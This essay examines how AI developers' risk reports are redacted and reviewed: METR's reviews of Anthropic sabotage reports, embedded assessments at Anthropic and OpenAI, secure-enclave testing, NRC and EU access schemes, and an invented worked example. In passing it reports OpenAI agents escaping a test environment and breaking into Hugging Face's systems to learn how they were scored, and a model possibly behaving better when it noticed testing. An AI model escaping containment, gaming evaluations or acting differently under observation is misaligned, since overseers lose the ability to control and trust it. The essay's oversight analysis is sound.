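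Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR agreed that these details were commercially sensitive or open to misuse. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing else was missing.

One set of redactions did affect METR's assessment. They covered Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 differed little from Opus 4. METR recommended a public summary, and Anthropic then stated in the final report that it had shared an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4, along with some details about Opus 4.1. Readers still didn't get the estimate, but they learned what kind of evidence existed and who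 had seen it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, after Anthropic revised its report and answered some points privately. A comment period should have roughly this effect, but here the public can't see which objections METR dropped or why.

METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), four redactions were for intellectual property and one was for public safety. METR had minor objections to two of these labels. It said that one of the four intellectual property passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety passage also concerned the company's operational security. METR thought that disclosing each of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat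 without significantly improving the public's understanding, although the company could have published part of one with little harm.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections to the reasoning were that the model might have noticed it was being tested and behaved better as a result, and that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. An expert could have made both objections from the public text.

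The most useful private information was in Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, not in the redacted passages. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for ones that might reward power-seeking. METR learned privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. This and other details led METR to downgrade one of its objections from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment in the report had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

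Neither fact was redacted, because Anthropic had never put either in the report. METR says it didn't assess whether the report should have included each thing Anthropic disclosed privately. Like the state laws, the four redaction questions therefore cover what a company blacks out but not what it leaves out. A fifth question could be what the reviewer had to learn privately that the report should have contained.

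METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of a draft written before release would not have that reassurance.

METR (2026) reviewed both the original text and a revision Anthropic sent on March 3, but recommended that readers refer to its review of the original. It did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) published both reviews of that section on May 8, said it expected Anthropic to update the public report, and promised another review if the changes affected its opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge.

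METR later reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report. It published its review of the misalignment section on October 20 and its review of the automated research section on November 5. Both came well after 30 days, though the target may not apply to reviews that the policy doesn't require. METR specialises in risks other than chemical and biological weapons, and its list of publications includes no review of the report's material on them. Anthropic would need a different reviewer for that subject, where hazard claims are strongest.

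### Reviewers inside the company

A reviewer who reads only a company's documents has to assume they are accurate. In March 2026 a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and in METR's view none severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report.

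*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls METR's engagement with Anthropic the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents much as employees do, usually in the company's offices. Some of the flaws METR found would have been very hard to notice without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a careful reader of the unredacted report would probably have missed them. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours of METR identifying it. But the engagement was a one-off by a single person, and METR's public account doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw.

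The second embedded assessment took place after OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits after early drafts of their report revealed limitations.

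According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There were also too many records for a small team to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators still found that a main motive of the models was to learn how their test was scored.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. The investigators described their limited access and explained how much the redactions mattered, so readers could take those limits into account. But a company that can delete nearly any finding has considerable influence over what investigators choose to write.

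METR and Redwood returned for three weeks to test OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. By then the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's had also promised continuous access.

### How much the public learns from a review

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public reporting:

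1. The public learns nothing, not even that a review took place.
2. The evaluators state that a review took place, and give its purpose and dates.
3. They publish a summary of the findings, the access they had, their uncertainties and their recommendations.
4. They publish a detailed report that adds the methods, the evidence and the reasoning.

A statement that a review happened can mislead readers into thinking the company passed. A summary helps more, but only a detailed report lets a competent reader check whether the reviewer's conclusion follows from the evidence. It also takes longer to clear and is more likely to reveal something dangerous. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter.

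They pair this with a narrow redaction right, similar to one that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed. Before publication, the developer gets a limited time to correct factual errors and request cuts. It may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or belongs to third parties, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluators keep control of the text and state whether any cut is material to their conclusions.

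The rule's effect depends heavily on how people interpret "commercially sensitive". Almost any bad result could put customers off, so a company could argue that the term covers the findings the rule is meant to protect. The evaluators' control over the text is therefore the important part. If they can publish their disagreement with a cut, the company has to decide whether the cut is worth the attention it would draw.

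METR has accepted looser terms to get companies to take part. In the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its nonpublic information. Each could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR still thought this was better than earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval, but acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Readers of such a report can't tell how many less relevant redactions companies made or whether another company withdrew.

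Brundage and colleagues grade reviews by how much confidence they can justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's reviews would presumably sit towards the lower end, because they were short and relied on the company's cooperation.

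An audit report would have to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and any reservations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps. Government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy, while the public would get a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

A stated level would let commenters distinguish a week of reading from a year of inspection. But the summary wouldn't include the reasoning, so they would have to trust the auditor. The public version of an AI impact statement should contain at least as much reasoning as METR's reviews do.

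### Checks in which neither side reveals its secret

A developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights to an evaluator, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its private test questions and train on them. Usually the evaluator sends the questions to the model over the internet and publishes only the scores. This protects the weights, but the questions pass through the developer's servers, so the evaluator has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them.

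A secure enclave could protect both. It is a sealed area of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see inside. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect a testing program and agree on what it may output, such as a single score.
2. The chip produces a signed record, called an attestation, that it is running exactly that program.
3. Each side checks the record, then sends its secret in encrypted form. Only the enclave can decrypt the weights and the questions.
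4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, demonstrated this arrangement with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). They used a small, openly available model and public questions in place of secret ones. The procedure worked, but testing a frontier model that uses tools for hours at a time would be far harder.

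Another method lets an outsider analyze private data without holding a copy. She writes her code using fake data in the same format. The owner checks that the code won't reveal too much, runs it on the real records and sends back the result. Researchers have used OpenMined's software this way to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. An evaluator could do the same with a developer's logs, for example to count how often staff reviewed a warning from a monitoring system. The owner could still refuse to run an awkward analysis, though a published list of refusals would make that visible.

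Cryptographers can also produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden model achieved a stated score without revealing anything else about the model. So far this has been practical only for models much smaller than frontier models, because generating the proof takes far more computation than running the test.

All of these methods prove that a certain program ran on certain data, but the developer could still supply a weaker model than the one it sells. To rule that out, it would have to publish a digital fingerprint of the weights and show that its commercial service uses those weights. Enclaves can also fail. In 2025 researchers used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, although they needed physical access to the server. A developer that hosts the test on its own machines has that access, so a neutral data centre would be safer.

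Technical checks work best for questions both sides can specify beforehand, such as whether a model's score exceeds a published threshold. They couldn't have replaced the reviewer at Anthropic, who found flaws partly by looking around and asking questions.

### Who pays, who chooses and what reviewers may say

METR is funded by donors and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. A developer therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but can decline to invite it back. Because METR's work requires access, this pressure may be almost as strong.

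The developer normally chooses the reviewer as well. Anthropic's choice needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a real check, but the trust helps to govern the company and can only accept or reject the names it receives. The Illinois audit law makes large developers hire an auditor every year but lets them choose which one. Voluntary reviews have a further bias because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, developers may be more willing to commission one when they expect a favourable result. A regulator could reduce both problems by listing qualified reviewers and assigning them.

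*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that existing risk-management standards call for independent review in general terms but give little guidance on how to secure independence. There is also little agreement on what external assessments of frontier models should cover, or on how developers should disclose the results and act on them.

Strict conflict rules can exclude the people who know most. A former Anthropic employee who kept her shares couldn't review its reports, however critical of the company she was. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to ban everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer, because so few people have the expertise. They want reviewers to disclose their conflicts, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and refuse any payment that depends on the findings. They also suggest rotating reviewers, and a waiting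 period before a reviewer may join a company she assessed or one of its competitors. Rotation requires more reviewers than exist today. METR carried out or took part in every review described here, so its blind spots could affect all of them.

Secrecy agreements limit what reviewers can do after finding a problem. Anthropic's policy forbids them to disclose confidential information, including the model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This rule is generous, but the confidential category is open-ended, and the policy doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over what belongs in it. A cautious reviewer may therefore leave out a point she was entitled to make.

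Charnock and colleagues propose that the agreement protect reviewers from lawsuits over good-faith work and preserve their whistleblowing rights. Reviewers would take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government if the company doesn't respond. Developers also have a legal worry, because a court may order the release of documents once they have shared them with outsiders. The agreement could require reviewers to tell the developer about such an order, where the law allows, so that the developer can ask the court to keep the material confidential.

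Attackers can also steal from reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A reviewer who works on the developer's premises and devices takes away less that could be stolen. This is a practical reason for embedded assessments even when the documents are short enough to email.

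## Restricted access for members of the public

Developers usually choose their own external reviewers, and everyone else has to rely on those reviewers' accounts. A few laws instead let people who object to a project, or want to study it, apply to read the withheld material themselves. The 2011 Diablo Canyon ruling held that NEPA gives them no right to such access, but a regulator can still offer it.

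### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withholds parts of many licence applications. One category of withheld information, sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information, includes proprietary, confidential commercial and security-related material, according to the NRC. Safeguards information, which has stricter rules, covers how plants protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage.

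Anyone who wants a hearing on an application has to file specific objections, called contentions, and may need the withheld pages to write them. The NRC therefore publishes instructions for requesting access alongside its notice of the application. NRC's *Vistra Operations Company LLC, and Energy Harbor Nuclear Generation, LLC* (2026) concerns the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio, whose owner wanted to move the reactor's pressure and temperature limits out of its licence and into a separate report. Access works like this:

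1. A would-be challenger writes to the NRC within 10 days of the notice. She must intend to seek a hearing and describe an interest of hers that the change could harm.
2. If she wants commercial or other sensitive material, she explains why the public version isn't enough to support a contention. If she wants safeguards information, she must show a "need to know", meaning that a specific contention depends on it and that she has the technical competence to use it. She can rely on an expert for the competence. Each person who will read the safeguards information also completes a background questionnaire, gives fingerprints and pays $403.
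3. NRC staff decide within 10 days whether she is likely to qualify for a hearing and whether she needs the material.
4. Approved readers typically sign a secrecy agreement. Readers of safeguards information must also pass the background check. They can store the documents themselves, subject to inspection, or read them at an approved site.
5. She files her contentions within 25 days of getting access, or by the general deadline on day 60 if that is later.

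If the staff find that a requester lacks a sufficient interest or need, the requester has five days to challenge the refusal before an administrative judge. A person about to fail the background check can see the records used in the decision and correct them. The plant's owner has five days to oppose any release that would harm the owner's interests outside the case.

The ten-day deadline for requests leaves very little time to notice the entry in the Federal Register, work out what might be wrong and hire an expert. The NRC accepts late requests only for good cause. It also warns that broad requests for safeguards information will probably fail, and that staff may redact documents even for people approved to read them.

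Almost nobody could use this material in an ordinary public comment. The comment period for Perry closed 30 days after the notice, but the target schedule gives staff until day 40 to prepare sensitive documents and propose secrecy terms, and until day 190 for safeguards information. The NRC posts every comment online without routinely editing it, so a comment that quoted the documents would break the secrecy agreement.

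A contention is stronger than a comment in that a judge has to rule on whether to admit it and then on its merits. But judges can keep filings off the public docket, so other residents may never read the argument.

The ruling may also come late. The NRC proposed to find that the Perry change raised no significant safety hazard. If it confirmed that finding, it could put the change into effect, normally after 60 days, and hold any hearing afterwards. A challenger could still be waiting for her background check four months later.

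The NRC will wait until the hearing is over to decide on a uranium enrichment plant that the company Orano wants to build in Tennessee. This case is closer to an AI impact statement, because NRC staff are preparing a full environmental impact statement and will publish everything except the withheld portions. According to NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026), the licensing board, the panel of judges hearing the case, must rule on contentions by day 140 and decide the whole case by day 315. The staff's deadline for safeguards information is still day 190. Even if the judges approved the secrecy terms that same day, the last filing on whether to admit a contention would arrive on day 250, leaving 65 days for the ruling, the hearing and the decision.

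Parts of Orano's application are classified, and anyone who reads them needs a security clearance, including the company's lawyers and its opponents. The judges can't reconsider whether information should be classified, so a critic with a clearance can dispute the contents of the documents but not their classification.

Challengers may soon have less time, because the NRC's proposed rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), aims to finish most contested cases within 8 to 14 months. They would have to say more about the merits of their objections in their first filings, which is hard for someone who hasn't yet seen the evidence. They could raise new issues later only with good cause.

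### Reading rooms for chemical accident scenarios

US plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must send the EPA a risk management plan. One part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, estimates the effects outside the plant of a worst-case release and of other accidents. The EPA planned to publish these analyses online. Security officials objected that a searchable national collection would help terrorists choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted access while the government studied the risk.

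Under the 2000 rule *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, the Department of Justice and EPA put online only the items they thought least useful to criminals and made the full analyses available on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms, according to an EPA fact sheet. The rule also created an indicator to help people learn whether chemical hazards could affect their community, and encouraged local emergency agencies to let people read the analyses for nearby plants.

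The EPA lets a visitor who shows photo identification read the analyses for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country. She may take notes but may not remove the pages or copy them mechanically.

The monthly limit keeps anyone from compiling the analyses into a target list. About 12,000 plants file these plans, so one visitor reading ten a month would need around a century to read them all. A resident worried about the two or three plants near her home can read their analyses in an afternoon.

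She can probably also use what she learned, since the restrictions limit copying and the number of plants she can read about, but don't seem to stop her from describing an accident scenario to her neighbours or quoting her notes at a permit hearing. However, the scheme isn't tied to any pending decision, so nobody has to answer her. Congress briefly required something closer to a consultation. According to FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*, plants had to hold a public meeting by February 5, 2000 and summarise their scenarios, although small businesses could post a summary instead. Companies could also release their own analyses without restriction.

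The reading rooms still exist, and as of August 2026 the rule in eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* required at least 50 of them. The EPA and the Justice Department share the work of running them, and the Justice Department's *Chemical Hazard Information* gives a telephone number for appointments. In 2008 the Justice Department asked visitors to call at least seven days ahead.

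The EPA said in a 2025 filing that visitors to the rooms must show identification and proof of residence to deter fraud and ensure they get only the information they are entitled to. There don't seem to be published figures on how many people have used the rooms. Use was probably light, since a visitor may have to travel a long way to read a document she can't copy. Light use wouldn't show that residents had no interest, because some could get the same information locally. But it would make the scheme's apparent safety weak evidence that its restrictions work, because few attackers may have tried to use the rooms, and nobody outside the government could easily tell if one had.

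### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026), the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no separate category for AI services.

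Article 40 of the act gives researchers two ways to get data. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts, in a form that software can process. For non-public data they need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" and then order the platform to provide it. The second procedure works as follows:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the platform's home country or in her own, which passes the application on with a first assessment. She must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. She must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children.
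2. The regulator in the platform's home country makes the decision and sets the terms. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), it has to take personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service into account. It may require a secure processing environment, which can be a physical room or a controlled computer system.
3. It sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is a formal order for the data.
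4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which reproduces the article, shows that the platform must also propose an alternative. The two sides can go to mediation.
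5. The researcher gets the data, and the regulator can withdraw access if she stops meeting the conditions.

Article 40's duty to propose an alternative is its most useful feature in a trade secret dispute. A platform that objects to handing over its full records might have to offer totals, a sample, or supervised access on its own premises, and the regulator can then compare the offer with what the researcher needs. California's redaction clause, by contrast, lets a developer remove a passage and describe its reason in general terms.

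Platforms and regulators must also publish information that helps researchers frame their requests (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). This helps outsiders request material they wouldn't otherwise have known about.

Vetted researchers can criticize a service publicly, since Article 40 requires them to commit to publishing their results free of charge. They couldn't publish confidential data, but they could report what it showed. But as in the reading rooms, no decision is pending and no company has to reply. They would also be studying a service already in use, so their findings would come too late for a comment on a draft. It is unclear whether a regulator would count a model's dangerous-capability tests as data about systemic risks, or would consider only matters such as illegal content. Nobody could test this on ChatGPT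 until about December 2026, because the extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company.

### A slow first year

The Commission's detailed rules on non-public data, adopted as a "delegated act", took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is mainly responsible for applying them, because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, in the first half of 2026, that the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to expect heavy demand and to prepare a formal data protection assessment if their work poses a high risk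 to people's privacy.

Researchers have more experience with public data, where the platform decides who qualifies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly over researchers' access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. Some rejected applicants may not have met the conditions, but that is unlikely to explain a rejection rate above 95%.

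In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case over German elections partly because it waited too long to sue. As in the NRC's procedure, an applicant can be denied access solely for acting too late, however good her reasons for wanting the data.

X then promised free access and faster decisions, and the Commission accepted its plan on July 15. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that much will change, because the Commission has disclosed few details of the new vetting process. He cites a tracker of researchers' applications in which X had granted no applicant direct access.

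For AI impact statements, it seems fairly clear that a regulator should decide requests for access, because a company judging requests for its own data has an incentive to refuse them or to keep asking questions. A regulator has less reason to refuse, but it can take most of a year just to get started, as happened in Ireland, and a comment period of 30 or 60 days would be over by then.

### Which conditions suit which secret

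The schemes protect against different kinds of leak:

| | NRC orders | Chemical reading rooms | DSA vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | People with an interest the project could harm | Any individual with identification | Researchers at research institutions, independent of commercial interests |
| Main protection | Secrecy agreement, plus background checks for safeguards information | No copies, and ten plants a month | Regulator's terms, which may include a secure environment |
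| Can the reader criticise in public? | Not if it would reveal withheld content | Probably, from notes | Yes, by publishing results |
| Does anyone have to answer? | Yes, a judge | No | No |

For trade secrets, the NRC's lighter procedure needs little change. It requires no background check or proof of expertise, only a reason for needing the document and a promise to keep it secret. The owner can object to a particular reader, which should keep out a consultant who also works for a rival. The DSA's ban on readers with commercial interests would be a useful addition. If a reader leaks a training method, the secrecy agreement makes it easier for the developer to prove its case against them. A reading room would be a poor choice, since a competitor's employee could show identification and copy a short list of training settings by hand.

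The number of readers matters much more for hazardous findings, because nobody can undo a leak. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a passage, by carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 readers and about 39% with 50. The 1% is only an illustration, but it makes sense both to check each reader and to admit few of them, because the total risk depends on each reader's chance of leaking and on the number of readers. Need-to-know rules also reduce what each reader can reveal. For example, a virologist challenging the result for one laboratory step doesn't need the results for the rest.

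Hazardous findings should therefore be handled under something like the NRC's procedure for safeguards information, with reading on site and staff checking any notes before they leave the room. Fingerprints and a questionnaire can reveal a criminal record, but they are little help in predicting whether someone will talk carelessly to a colleague. The ten-a-month limit from the reading rooms gives no protection when a single passage is enough to cause harm. It would suit a large collection of items that are individually only mildly sensitive, such as several hundred private test questions.

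Background checks are also too slow for AI. The NRC allows up to 180 days to complete one after it receives a request, and a developer may release several models in that time. A regulator could clear a group of critics before any draft exists and let community groups, universities and professional bodies nominate them. The H5N1 dispute shows the risk of waiting to do this until a dangerous finding turns up.

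The regulator would then need to keep the comment period open until the approved readers had seen the material and had time to write. They would have to submit their comments through a confidential channel, with a public version that removed only the hazardous details. The regulator could reply in the same two forms, so that other people could at least see that someone had raised a serious objection and whether it led to a change.

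### Two classes of public

Under restricted access, some members of the public may read the evidence and the rest have to trust them. The conditions also favour those who already have influence. A DSA researcher must be affiliated with an institution. Someone challenging a nuclear plant needs an interest that the project could harm and, for safeguards information, an expert willing to work within a 10-day deadline. The $403 fee is small compared with the cost of the expert. A town council near a laboratory might have more at stake than anyone with access and still have no one approved to read the evidence.

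Signing a secrecy agreement can also make critics less willing to speak publicly. A biologist who has read a confidential test result may later hesitate to make a similar point in public, even if she worked it out from published papers, because she might have to prove where she got it. The agency can also tell everyone else that independent critics have seen the material, and feel less pressure to publish it.

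Defenders of restricted access can answer that secrecy has already created two classes, with the developer and a few officials in one and everyone else in the other. Letting in opponents adds people to the first class who have a reason to look for mistakes, and an official or a reviewer invited by the company may not have that reason. Those who remain outside lose no information, and they can still make comments that don't depend on the withheld pages.

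This reply works only if restricted access adds to what the public can read. If a developer could move a test score from the published draft into a reading room whenever it liked, ordinary commenters would be worse off. The regulator should therefore first decide whether a passage needs to be secret, and consider restricted access only for passages that do.

The objection is also stronger for trade secrets than for hazardous findings. A rule that lets only academics read trade secrets would exclude a town council for no good reason. The NRC doesn't require technical competence before releasing commercial material, and an AI rule shouldn't either. A rule for hazardous findings is meant to exclude nearly everyone, so the fairest thing a regulator can do is pay for affected groups' experts and let those groups choose some of the few people given access. It could also publish how many people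 applied, how many it refused and why.

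## A comment procedure worked through for one model

The company, the model, the law and every test result in this example are invented. Larkfield sells access to AI models and keeps the weights on its own servers. It wants to release a new model, Larkfield-3, to the general public. The law requires it first to publish a draft impact statement, take comments and answer them. Like NEPA, the law leaves the decision to Larkfield, but the company can't release the model until it has published a final statement and a record of its decision. A regulator holds the unredacted text and decides what can stay secret. No US law currently works this way.

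The draft compares three options: general release with a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests, release to vetted business customers only, and waiting. Larkfield prefers general release. It concludes that the model gives novices no significant help with a biological weapon, and that its own internal use of the model carries little risk. Critics want to see more of five items in the draft:

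| Item | What the public reads | Who reads the rest | Reason logged | When the withholding lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A range, 1 to 3 × 10^26 operations | The regulator | Trade secret | Two years after release |
| Training-data sources | Broad categories, plus a reviewer's finding on leaked test questions and dangerous material | The regulator, the reviewer, and anyone who signs a secrecy agreement and doesn't work for a rival | Trade secret | Two years after release |
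| Biology trial with novices | Method, overall success rates, a sample task with details cut, and a risk rating | The regulator, a biology reviewer and four cleared readers | Public safety | Twelve months after release, unless a new committee renews it |
| Monitored share of internal agent activity | A range, 70% to 90% | The regulator and evaluators working inside the company | Cybersecurity | When monitors cover the gaps, or after six months |
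| Unrepaired safeguard weakness | That it exists, a severity rating and a repair date | The regulator and the reviewer who tests the repair | Public safety | 30 days after the reviewer confirms the repair |

The regulator sets the ranges for computing power in advance, so a company can't pick one that hides a jump. Larkfield's previous model fell in the next range down, 3 × 10^25 to 10^26. A commenter can therefore tell that the new model used more computing power, though the increase could be slight or as much as tenfold. She doesn't need the exact figure, because the test results measure what the model can do more directly.

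The reviewer searches the training data for questions from Larkfield's safety tests and finds 9 of the 300 questions in one biology test. Larkfield rescores the test without them. The public never sees the list of data sources, but it learns that one score was slightly too high.

### The biology trial

Larkfield asked 80 novices to complete a harmless multi-stage laboratory task. Half had only the internet, and half also had Larkfield-3 with its filter switched off. Four people in the first group finished (10%), and ten in the second group did (25%). Before the trial, Larkfield had defined "significant help" as a rise of 20 percentage points. The rise was 15 points, so Larkfield concluded that the help was not significant.

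Larkfield withholds the results for each stage as hazardous. A statistician can still check the conclusion from the public figures. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.083

so the 95% confidence interval is about 15 ± 16 points, or −1 to 31. The trial is compatible with no help at all, and also with help well above Larkfield's own threshold. If the measured rise stayed at 15 points, Larkfield would need an interval of ±5 points to rule out a rise of 20. That would take about 430 people in each group. Larkfield can't run such a trial in time, so it has to claim less.

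The statistician could not have found this problem from the risk rating, which was "low". Jackson and colleagues describe a method for sorting AI risks into bands and documenting the assumptions and uncertainty behind each estimate. But they report that the field has no agreed best practice for modelling these risks, so one company's "low" could be another's "moderate". A rating can reasonably replace the stage results only if the overall figures appear beside it.

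The expiry date also works differently for hazardous passages. If Larkfield forgets to renew a trade secret claim, it loses money, and the regulator can let the claim lapse automatically. A hazardous passage shouldn't become public just because nobody renewed the permission to withhold it. If twelve months pass without a renewal, Larkfield loses that permission, but the regulator checks the passage before anyone publishes it.

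### Monitoring and the unrepaired weakness

Larkfield's staff already use Larkfield-3 as an agent to write code and run experiments. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check whether monitors cover consequential agent activity and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the flags properly. A company could monitor 90% of all activity and still miss its riskiest systems. Larkfield therefore counts only actions that could change important code, use passwords or reach the internet when it calculates its range. It keeps its list of unmonitored systems secret, partly because its agents might read anything the company publishes.

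The weakness lets users get past the biology filter. Larkfield reports that outside testers needed 11 hours to find it, rates it as severe and promises a repair by day 50. If the repair fails, the regulator reconsiders every six months whether the secrecy should continue.

### Seventy days from draft to decision

| Day | Step | Tried, or only on paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The regulator clears a pool of critics. A hazard committee signs each safety-based withholding. Larkfield files the full text. | Nuclear regulators clear readers case by case. The committee is Navaie's untested proposal. |
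| 0 | Larkfield publishes the draft and an index of what it withheld. Public comment and the restricted review both begin. | Agencies have published drafts for decades. FOIA indexes normally come only after a lawsuit. |
| 1–10 | Anyone may dispute an entry in the index. | Only on paper for AI. |
| 15 | Larkfield answers the disputes. | Only on paper for AI. |
| 20 | The regulator rules on trade secret claims, and a fresh committee rules on hazard claims. | The European Medicines Agency rules on drug companies' redactions, without this deadline. |
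| 22 | Larkfield publishes any passage it has lost the right to withhold. | Only on paper for AI. |
| 30 | External reviewers publish their findings. Cleared readers file confidential comments, each with a public version. | METR has published reviews of Anthropic's reports, but for models already on sale. Nobody has tried the two-part comments for AI. |
| 45 | Public comment closes. | Common in environmental reviews. |
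| 60 | Larkfield publishes the final statement, its answers to both groups and a list of changes. | Agencies have long answered public comments. Answering both groups exists only on paper. |
| 61–69 | Cleared readers check the confidential answers. The regulator confirms that Larkfield has dealt with each substantive point. | Only on paper. |
| 70 | Larkfield publishes its decision and reasons. | Agencies do this. AI developers don't have to. |

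On day 6, a security engineer disputes the range for monitored activity, arguing that 70% and 90% call for very different precautions. Larkfield replies that the exact figure would reveal how weak its defences are. The regulator rules that one percentage doesn't show an attacker where the gaps are, and Larkfield publishes the figure, 78%, on day 22. The engineer then has 23 days to use it, and she asks Larkfield to cut off internet access for agents on unmonitored systems. The company agrees.

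If Larkfield had sued to keep the figure secret, it could have kept withholding it until the court ruled, but it couldn't have used the figure in the final statement to argue that its internal use of the model was safe. This rule discourages Larkfield from suing over evidence it needs, but still lets it defend a secret that its conclusions don't rest on.

In the restricted review, a cleared virologist reads the stage results, which the statistician couldn't see, and objects that most of the gain came at a single stage. Someone stuck only at that stage would get far more help than the overall rate suggests. The public version of her comment doesn't name the stage. Larkfield accepts the point and publishes the change to its conclusion.

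On day 52 the reviewer retests the filter and finds that a reworded version of the trick still works. Larkfield also can't show that the model is harmless without the filter, so on day 70 it decides to release the model to vetted customers only and to reconsider once the repair works. It could lawfully have chosen general release, but it would have had to explain that choice with these objections on the record.

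### Comparison with NEPA and with the pace of releases

Seventy days is close to what federal agencies still recommend. EPA's *Environmental Impact Statement Filing Guidance* recommends 45 calendar days for comment on a draft and 30 days for review of the final statement. Some agencies allow more time. According to PolicyRisk's *EPA Shares Routine Environmental Review Deadlines* (2026), the Forest Service took comments on a New Hampshire ski resort until August 27, about 90 days after the notice.

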